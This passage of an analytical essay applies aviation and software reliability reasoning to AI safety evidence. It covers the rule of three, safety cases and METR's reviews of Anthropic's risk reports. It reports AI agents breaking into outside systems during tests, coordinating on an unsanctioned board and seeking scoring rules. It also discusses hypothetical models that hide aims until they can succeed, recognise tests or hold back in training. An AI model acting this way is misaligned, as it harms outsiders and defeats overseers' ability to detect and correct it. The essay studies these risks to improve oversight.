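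The same arithmetic helps explain why the fleet kept flying. Most of the 15 predicted crashes were decades away, in aircraft that Boeing had not yet built, and Boeing expected to have new software ready within months. About 300 aircraft flying nine hours a day would take more than four months to reach 360,000 hours, and at one accident per 34 million hours, the chance of a crash in that time is around 1%. The FAA also thought it had already lowered the risk. Aerospace America reports that its administrator, Steve Dickson, later defended the decision to keep the fleet flying by pointing to the emergency directive. A spokesman said that such analyses tend to overstate risk.

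On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, 132 days after the first MAX crash. China grounded the type the next day, and European regulators followed. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March, when satellite tracking and evidence from the site linked the two crashes. The MAX returned to service in the United States only after the FAA approved a corrected design in November 2020.

The weak point was *C*, an assumption about pilots much like the one Boeing had wrongly made during approval. The directive gave crews a procedure for an uncommanded movement of the tail but did not mention MCAS, an omission the House Transportation Committee examined in its final report. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the tail's motor, as the directive required, but at high speed they could not turn the manual wheel to bring the nose up. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

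The FAA also had a reason to doubt its estimate in December. The whole MAX fleet had flown well under a million hours before the first crash. At the estimated rate of one accident per 34 million hours, the chance of any such crash by then was less than 3%. One crash could still have been bad luck, because regulators analyse so many defects that some unlikely accidents are bound to happen. But when a type is that new, a single crash should count heavily against a calculation, because there are so few safe flying hours to support it. Grounding a few hundred aircraft for a few months would have been very expensive for airlines, but it would have saved 157 lives.

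### Downer's paradox

John Downer, a sociologist who studies how engineers know that things are safe, thinks no amount of testing or calculation could prevent every mistake of this kind. Downer argues this in a paper, *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), and a book, *Rational Accidents* (2024).

Regulators require that catastrophic failures happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No test lasts that long, so engineers have to infer the rate from shorter tests and from models, and each time they must judge which differences between the test and real flight matter. To certify a jet engine, for example, they fire dead birds into it, and they have to choose the weight and number of birds. In January 2009 an Airbus landed on the Hudson River in New York after both engines lost thrust. It had flown into Canada geese about twice as heavy as the largest bird its engines had to withstand.

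Every aircraft depends on thousands of judgements like this. A few will be wrong even though they were reasonable, and some of those errors will kill people. Downer calls the resulting accidents "epistemic accidents". The Comet's fatigue test fits this description well. If such errors are unavoidable, though, it is hard to see how anyone could build an airliner as reliable as regulators demand, or know that they had done so.

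Yet airliners are extremely reliable. Downer argues that the knowledge behind this reliability comes from experience in service. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and airlines fly them for enormous numbers of hours. Investigators study each failure, and the repair goes into aircraft that will stay much the same for decades. On this view, a new type is trustworthy mainly because it resembles old ones, and people credit the calculations in a certification file with reliability that came largely from experience. Downer's main contrast is with nuclear reactors, which go through similar calculations but number only a few hundred, in many different designs.

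Aviation learned to keep aircraft safe through long experience and many deaths. Since 1959, the jets in Boeing's summary have flown 1,969 million hours and made 998 million departures. They have had 645 fatal accidents, which killed more than 30,000 people on board.

The 787's batteries are good evidence for Downer, because Boeing had no experience to draw on and its estimate of their failure rate was badly wrong. It chose lithium-ion batteries, which no airliner had used in this way, and calculated that one would emit smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013 two failed within days of each other, when the whole fleet had flown about 52,000 hours. That was nearly 400 times the predicted rate, and the FAA grounded the type for three months.

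### Objections to Downer

The rest of the 787 is harder for Downer to explain. Much of its structure is carbon fibre, a large change from aluminium, and it flew for more than 13 years before its first fatal crash, whose cause is still unknown. The Airbus A380 has never had a fatal accident. If reliability came mainly from slow change, these new designs should have been dangerous early on, as the first jets were. Downer can reply that these aircraft kept most of what earlier types had taught and that manufacturers had already used carbon fibre in smaller parts. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any successful new aircraft will resemble its predecessors in some way.

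Slow design change did not protect the 737 MAX either. Its basic design was half a century old, and Boeing added MCAS partly to make the new version handle like the old one, so that pilots would need little extra training. A correct hazard classification could have prevented the crashes, but the flaw was corrected from experience in service only after two of them.

The service record of a single aircraft type is also too short to confirm that the type meets the accepted limit. At that limit, a particular catastrophic failure should occur about twice in the nearly two billion hours that Boeing counts, and one type flies only a small part of those hours. Service experience therefore reduces the problem Downer describes but does not remove it, because engineers still have to assume that experience with older aircraft applies to the new one, which is another judgement about which differences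 matter.

Downer seems right that certification calculations could not by themselves justify today's confidence in airliners, but they still contribute a lot. If the industry put untested designs into service and waited for crashes, passengers would stop flying long before it had learned enough.

### What learning from service requires

Five conditions have to hold before a record of operation can support this much confidence.

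- There must be many similar units. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, which made fewer than 100,000 flights. Until July 2000 no passenger had died on one. After a single crash, Concorde had one of the worst fatal accident rates of any jet.
- The units must often meet the conditions that could make them fail. An airliner lands several times a day, so its landing gear soon builds up a record. An emergency system that crews almost never use does not.
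- People must be able to survive the losses. A crash is a disaster for those on board, but it leaves behind wreckage, investigators and thousands of other aircraft to repair.
- Those who see a failure must report it, and others must be able to check what they say. Missing reports make a record look better than it is.
- The design must change slowly enough that yesterday's failures still apply to it, and that a repair has time to pay off.

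A popular AI model easily meets the first condition, because millions of people use identical copies of it. But its developer may replace it within months and may not know which lessons still apply to the next version. The record also consists mostly of ordinary requests, which rarely give a model an incentive to misbehave. And reporting depends on people noticing failures, which a misaligned model might try to hide.

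## How much failure-free operation shows that a disaster is rare

A record without a single disaster puts an upper limit on how often disasters can be happening, but it does not show that they cannot happen. A short calculation gives the limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same small probability *p* of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

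(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an event has not occurred in n trials, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, a surgeon who has performed 3,000 operations without a death can be 95% confident that the risk of death is below 1 in 1,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

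The rule also works for hours of operation.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One system running nonstop | 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row is the rate aviation regulators accept for a catastrophic failure condition. Even if a particular failure had never occurred in the nearly two billion hours Boeing counts, that record would not quite rule out a rate of one failure per billion hours.

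### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, applied this kind of reasoning to software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would have to run a single copy for 1.14 million years on average, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see one failure.

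Programmers usually repair a program as they test it, but reaching the target this way can take far too long, because common bugs show up first and each bug takes longer to find than the last. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on fewer than 0.1% after they had removed six. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

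Testers can save a lot of time if the program rarely has to act. For a program that receives one input a day, the wait of 1.14 million years falls to about 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all.

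Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the answer that at least two of them give. If each version is wrong once in a million runs and their errors are independent, two will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

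When programs are more reliable, a test may not reveal that they tend to fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed that the versions fail independently would claim a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

### An even chance of lasting as long again

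Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a system that has never failed is likely to keep going. Suppose an observer has watched it run for *t* hours and began with no idea of its failure rate *λ*, treating every value as equally plausible. Each rate gets a weight of e^(−*λt*), the chance that it would have produced the clean record. Averaged over those weights, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is

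∫e^(−*λ*(*t* + *s*)) d*λ* ÷ ∫e^(−*λt*) d*λ* = *t*/(*t* + *s*).

If *s* equals *t*, the probability is one half. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion more hours without failure must therefore have already seen a billion hours without one.

There is more than one way to represent knowing nothing, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different choices can lead to conflicting conclusions. Another common choice gives low failure rates more weight, in proportion to 1/√*λ*. This raises the even chance to 71%, which is still far too little confidence for an airliner.

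An observer who starts with good reasons to trust the system can end with more confidence, but a short test adds little to that confidence. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and the observer concludes that it has an even chance of lasting another million. For that, the observer must have put the chance of lasting a million hours at about 46% before the test.

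### Where prior evidence comes from

Strong prior beliefs need evidence of their own, such as the record of earlier products that used the same methods. If all *n* of those products met their extreme reliability targets and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet its target is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is still one chance in 12 that the next product will miss its target. Establishing that a product met such a target takes a vast amount of service. Airliners have accumulated that much service, as Downer argues, but software developers have no accepted way to measure whether a new program is similar enough to an old one. Littlewood and Strigini ask, for example, how similar an automatic landing system is to an electronic flight-control system.

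In a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) suggest asking how likely a program is to be perfect. A proof or a careful review is evidence that a program contains no dangerous fault, but it does not directly show how often the program fails. At one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that chance grows the longer the fleet flies. If engineers had good grounds to be 99% sure that a program contains no dangerous fault, the chance that it would ever cause a disaster would be at most 1%, however long the fleet flew. To justify the 99%, though, they would need to know how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects those figures.

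Designers can also avoid relying so heavily on one program. Around 1990, British nuclear guidelines did not let designers assume that safety software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so a plant that required greater reliability had to have a separate safety system. Testers can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 by running 30,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure. Faster computers have made such tests much easier, but a mistake in the simulator, or in the program that checks the answers, could still hide a failure.

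### Concorde

Concorde had a perfect safety record from 1976 until 25 July 2000, when one crashed after taking off from Paris. The crash killed 109 people on board and four others, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Aérospatiale / BAC Concorde 101 F-BTSC*. Days later, Phillips (2000) wrote in the *Washington Post* that the crash had turned Concorde from the safest plane on earth into the most dangerous, "statistically speaking".

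Boeing's summary for 2001 gives Concorde a rate of 12.02 hull losses (aircraft damaged beyond economic repair) per million departures, compared with 1.72 for all jets. Concorde had one loss, so its rate implies about 83,000 departures.

Concorde's perfect record before the crash was never good evidence that it was unusually safe. By the rule of three, 83,000 departures without a loss are compatible with a loss rate as high as 36 per million, about 21 times the average. An average jet would have had an 87% chance of the same record. The crash was not strong evidence that Concorde was unusually dangerous either, because an average jet would have had a 13% chance of at least one loss in that many departures. With one loss, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.3 to 67 per million.

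Concorde's minor incidents were more informative. *CONC, vicinity Paris Charles de Gaulle France, 2000* describes how a single burst tyre led to a major fuel leak near a source of ignition. Investigators knew of 57 cases of burst or punctured tyres. Tyrepress' *Concorde "Had History Of Tyre Failures"* reports that tyre failures had damaged fuel tanks at least six times before the crash, about once in 14,000 flights. If one in ten of those events had destroyed the aircraft, Concorde would have lost about seven aircraft per million flights, four times the average. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, but engineers could have tried to estimate the real fraction before the crash.

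### A billion harmless conversations

A billion harmless conversations with an AI model would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than three in a billion end in disaster. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that language models in use handle billions of queries a day. At a billion conversations a day, that limit would still allow up to three disasters a day.

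More traffic lowers the upper limit on the disaster rate per conversation, but that limit then applies to more conversations. The limit for the whole service therefore depends on how long it has run. After a year without a disaster, at constant traffic, the 95% upper limit is three disasters a year. Someone with no other evidence should put the chance of a second year without a disaster at only 50%.

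Heavy use helps expose ordinary faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. With a million copies running, such a fault would cause about 200 errors a year. However, the rule of three assumes independent trials and a constant chance of failure, and AI models can violate both.

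All copies of a model have the same weights, so a news event that made one copy misbehave could make many misbehave on the same day, much as one software fault could shut down all four generator control units on a 787. A year might contain only 300 events of that kind, however many conversations took place. If the model didn't misbehave during any of them, the upper limit on the chance of misbehavior would be 1% per event.

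The mix of inputs also changes. Suppose one conversation in ten million gives the model a real chance to do serious harm. A billion conversations then contain only 100 such chances, so a perfect record shows only that the model does serious harm in fewer than 3% of them. If companies later give the model more access, so that one conversation in a thousand offers such a chance, the rate of disaster could be 10,000 times the original limit.

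The count of failure-free operation starts again with each new version. The old version's record is still useful as prior evidence, and more so the more alike the two versions are. If five earlier versions were harmless and nothing else is known, the formula for earlier products gives a one in seven chance that the sixth is harmful. Developers usually know more than that, but they also tend to make each version more capable.

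The limit also depends on people noticing failures. If they would recognise only one harmful conversation in ten, a billion apparently harmless conversations give an upper limit of 30 harmful conversations per billion.

The most serious difficulty is that a model might wait for an opportunity. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim and will behave well until it could succeed. A harmless model and a waiting model would produce the same clean record, so after a billion conversations the chance is still 10%. Models already often recognise tests, and a waiting model would only need to recognise that it could not yet succeed.

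### Forecasting behaviour that tests have not shown

The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, also measured how close each trial came to failure. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small probability of answering it on another attempt. The researchers estimated this probability for each query, then used the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of queries.

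In their method, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the chance rises to about one in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten riskiest queries in each test.

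They tested it on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk across 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

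The researchers also gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points on questions where the bad answer was never the more likely one in the small test. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what a model would do with real tools.

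This improves on counting failures because it can give a warning before the first one. But Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold beyond their test, and they assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries. The method also needs risk to rise gradually from one query to the next. If a model misbehaves only when a rare signal appears, its chance of misbehaving could be almost zero on every test query and very high once the signal appears, which leaves no trend to extrapolate.

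### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at learning the test's scoring rules. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

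Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

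In aviation, a precursor is a lesser event that shares a cause or early steps with a possible disaster, as Concorde's damaged fuel tanks did. The break-ins are precursors to one kind of disaster, in which agents pursue a task so single-mindedly that they ignore limits and harm outsiders. The mistaken belief in a simulation only partly excuses them. UK AISI replayed a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack.

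The break-ins are harder to turn into a failure rate. Analysts would need to know how many comparable test runs gave agents a chance to reach outside systems, and how many of those agents stayed within their limits. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in contact with one another, so their attack is closer to a single event than to 700 independent failures.

Precursors also have to lead to lasting repairs. Astra passed the test that OpenAI built after the break-in, but still attacked outside targets in some of UK AISI's simulations. The incidents are much weaker evidence about a model that conceals its aims and waits. Such a model would have had good reason not to attack during a test, so fixing the recklessness would not show that the next model isn't doing the same.

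## Safety cases and outside reviews of AI models

Test results, service records and expert judgement each leave gaps, so someone has to explain how together they support a conclusion about whether a system is safe. In several dangerous industries, the company responsible for the system must write this explanation in a document called a safety case.

### Claim, context, evidence and argument

In July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator be required to show, in a safety case, how it controls the dangers of its own platform. Britain made this a legal duty in 1992 and extended the approach to railways two years later. Its armed forces also use safety cases for aircraft, and *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software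 Systems?* (2018) lists international standards that recommend them for cars, railway electronics and radioactive waste.

A safety case for a railway signal might have these parts:

- **Claim:** the signal will wrongly show green less than once in 100,000 years.
- **Context:** this model of signal, on this line, with an inspection every six months.
- **Evidence:** laboratory tests, failure records and an analysis of the circuits.
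- **Argument:** the signal can wrongly show green only if two relays stick at once, the relays share no parts or power supply, and the tests measured how often each one sticks.

In a large safety case, engineers split the main claim into smaller claims, and split those again, until each one rests directly on evidence. Without this argument, a reader could not tell which danger each test rules out.

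Common Criteria laboratories and the FAA mostly check a product against requirements set in advance. The writer of a safety case chooses the argument, which suits a new kind of system that has no detailed standard yet, but also chooses the evidence.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had already drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with QinetiQ, another defence company, as independent adviser.

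The government commissioned a barrister, Haddon-Cave, to investigate. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He called the actual safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (reprinted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). According to Haddon-Cave, BAE left about 40% of the hazards unresolved but gave the ministry the impression that the work was complete, and QinetiQ did not press hard enough.

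The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. But engineers had added the refuelling system only in 1982, so the flights before then were no evidence that it was safe. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Lord Cullen's warning, from a rail inquiry, that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves". The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

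### Does the format invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the problem with safety cases is their format. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she argues that confirmation bias will lead people who set out to show that a system is safe to notice the evidence that it is and explain away the rest. An engineer who sets out to show how the system could kill someone will look for different evidence. Leveson also worries that regulators who read a persuasive case will adopt its writer's way of thinking when they should be challenging the case.

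Defenders of safety cases reply that the same bias should then affect every kind of approval. In *NYTimes*, a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2014) asked why the manufacturers' employees who approve aircraft for the FAA "don't suffer from it in spades". Another message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies submit the same case for the same equipment to both aviation regulators and safety-case assessors.

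The 737 MAX has since weakened the first half of this reply, because it showed that aviation does suffer from this bias, at least sometimes. Some Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf did not tell the agency about a test pilot's alarming simulator result. But the MAX also supports the other half, that the bias is not specific to safety cases, because the plane went through ordinary certification. The bias seems to come from letting the maker select the evidence, whether or not the document is called a safety case.

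Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. They reject as false another common complaint, that companies write safety cases only at the end of development. They also point out that nobody has shown whether most safety activities work or are worth their cost. That is a fair point, but it means the argument for using safety cases still rests on experience and plausibility.

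One partial remedy is to include the objections in the document. Engineers call these defeaters, meaning statements that would make part of the argument fail if they were true. A reviewer can then ask what the writer did about each one and add any that are missing.

### Safety cases for AI

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments that an AI developer might make for a model's safety. The developer could argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried (inability), that safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it if it did try (control), or that it would not try, although it could (trustworthiness). Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in order, as models became able to cause a catastrophe and later to get past the safeguards. They added a fourth type, in which people defer to the judgement of AI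 advisers that they have good reason to trust.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case early and use it throughout a system's life to find hazards and design them out. Alignment researchers mostly propose to write one after training, to justify releasing a finished model. The complaint that Habli and colleagues could dismiss in other industries is therefore largely true of AI. This matters because a developer who has just spent heavily on a model will find it hard to report that the model is unsafe.

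The most detailed attempt at a trustworthiness argument comes from UK AISI. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, sends back a paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, in which the agent fakes results. Their case rests on four claims:

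1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
2. A model that plays well gives honest answers nearly all the time.
3. Continued training keeps it honest while it is in use.
4. A few dishonest answers cannot do unacceptable harm in this setting.

Each claim has its own tree of smaller claims. The tree under the first claim looks like this, in simplified form:

| Claim | What supports it |
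|---|---|
| **1. The model plays debate about as well as possible** | A, B and C together |
| A. Models with realistic computing power can play that well | A mathematical proof |
| B. Training has stopped producing improvements | Scores level off, and the answers look reasonable |
| C. It stopped because the models reached the best play | C1, C2 and C3 together |
| C1. Training can find the best play in a realistic time | Weak: a theorem about simpler games |
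| C2. The main way for this to fail is exploration hacking | **No evidence: the box is blank** |
| C3. The models did not engage in exploration hacking | **Nobody knows how to show this reliably** |

In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying certain good moves during training so that training never rewards them. For example, a model trained to debate might never use an argument that would expose a certain kind of lie, so that the lie stays available to it. Its scores would still level off, just as they would if it had learned to debate perfectly.

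Buhl and colleagues call C2 "mostly a hunch". They also have no good evidence that training won't get stuck at mediocre play, which could happen without any scheming by the model. They list several ideas for C3, such as freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's score barely falls, it probably had not been holding back. Another box is blank under claim 2, where they assume that small errors in the debaters' estimates don't change the final answer.

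To illustrate Claim 4, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of them are dishonest on average, and effective sabotage requires at least 30 dishonest actions in the same run. If the errors are independent, the agent would reach that threshold in about one run in five million. But a model that was honest for 99 runs and dishonest throughout the hundredth would have the same average error rate and could sabotage one run in 100. The sketch relies on continued training to keep errors from building up, and on the resets to stop separate runs from coordinating. Buhl and colleagues concede that copies of one model might coordinate anyway.

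They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Even a complete version would cover only settings where it takes many bad actions to do serious harm, which probably excludes the most dangerous systems. Still, the sketch shows readers which parts are unfinished, which the Nimrod safety case failed to do.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published a trial version of such a document for its own models in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that the models' misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe as very low but not fully negligible. METR reviewed that report and several of its successors. In a March review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. By the rule of three,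 weeks without an incident are weak support for a claim about rare disasters. In May, METR (2026) found that a section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise it.

The August 2026 report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. It raised Anthropic's rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds the rating on eight claims, and three of them carry most of the weight:

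- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the skills to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
- It is "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects all its behaviour and that nobody has detected.
- If a model does have such misalignment, Anthropic is only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic gives four reasons for the second claim: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. Four reasons are better than one if they can fail separately. But if earlier models had concealed their aims, Anthropic's experience with them would be misleading for the same reason as its tests. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

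### METR's October review

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but redacted nothing.

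Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models in July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

In the terminology of 2024, METR accepted an inability argument but was not persuaded by the trustworthiness argument. Its agreement is therefore good news about the models of July 2026, but provides very little evidence about whether they were aligned. An inability argument also gets weaker as models become more capable. If Anthropic's methods could not detect a higher risk, a more dangerous model might have received the same rating.

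The review also shows why outsiders need to see more than the public document. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### More access, less to show

Anthropic has since let METR see much more. In October it began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has, and Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

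METR used wider access for two documents it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

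Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety cases. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute. Cotra wants investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. By that standard, the November assessment gave up a lot to gain access.

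Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the reviewer writes anything. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins into real systems and found three. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material for METR later noticed a set of transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth break-in there. A much wider scan, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious.

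### How METR compares with older reviewers

| | Common Criteria | Aviation | METR's reviews of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written standard | International criteria, but the manufacturer writes the security target | Detailed regulations | None that developers share |
| Who pays the reviewer | The manufacturer | Taxpayers, though manufacturers pay delegated staff | Mostly donors |
| Power to refuse | A government body can withhold the certificate | The regulator can withhold approval or ground a fleet | None |
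| Duty to report incidents | Slight in older schemes, stronger in the EU's new one | Broad legal duty | State laws, for the most serious incidents |

Without a shared standard, METR can disagree with Anthropic but cannot find that Anthropic has failed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed four companies together, but all four took part by choice. Six companies, including Anthropic, have agreed under a voluntary accord with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

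Under the accord, the companies will hire their own auditors, the arrangement that rewarded lenient Common Criteria laboratories. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). METR is funded by donations, so it has mostly avoided the conflict of interest that comes from being paid by the companies it reviews, but it depends on AI companies for access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and because METR staff have social ties to AI companies and share a building with some of their employees. Gyges notes that an accountant in that position would probably have to decline the audit. The criticism about authority is more serious, because METR's published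 reviews are more critical than one would expect from a captive reviewer, but nothing obliges Anthropic to act on them.

A regulator's power to refuse approval depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof and what they must prove. An aircraft manufacturer must show that its design is safe, and the design is not approved if the evidence is inadequate. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from the campaigner Nathan Calvin that this bar is enormously high. METR's October verdict that the evidence was "far from adequate" to rule out misalignment would be a reason to refuse approval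 under an aviation-style rule, but it would give the government no grounds to act under the draft bill.

The law has moved furthest on incident reporting. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require it within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). But California's definition mostly covers events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, plus some cases in which a model deceives its developer outside a test. The break-ins of 2026 injured nobody and happened during tests, so most probably would not qualify. Aircraft manufacturers must report an engine fire even if nobody is hurt, and regulators learn most from such reports.

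Deadlines also do nothing about failures that nobody has noticed. The fourth break-in happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Its August report also disclosed that a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

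## Withdrawing a verdict, and failures that cannot be undone

An outside review does little good unless somebody can act on it by taking a faulty system out of use. Aviation regulators can ground a fleet, and standards bodies can retire a cipher. Because they can withdraw an approval, they can risk giving one that may turn out to be wrong. A mistaken approval still does harm, but people can stop the harm, learn from it and replace the design.

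### Retiring DES and SHA-1

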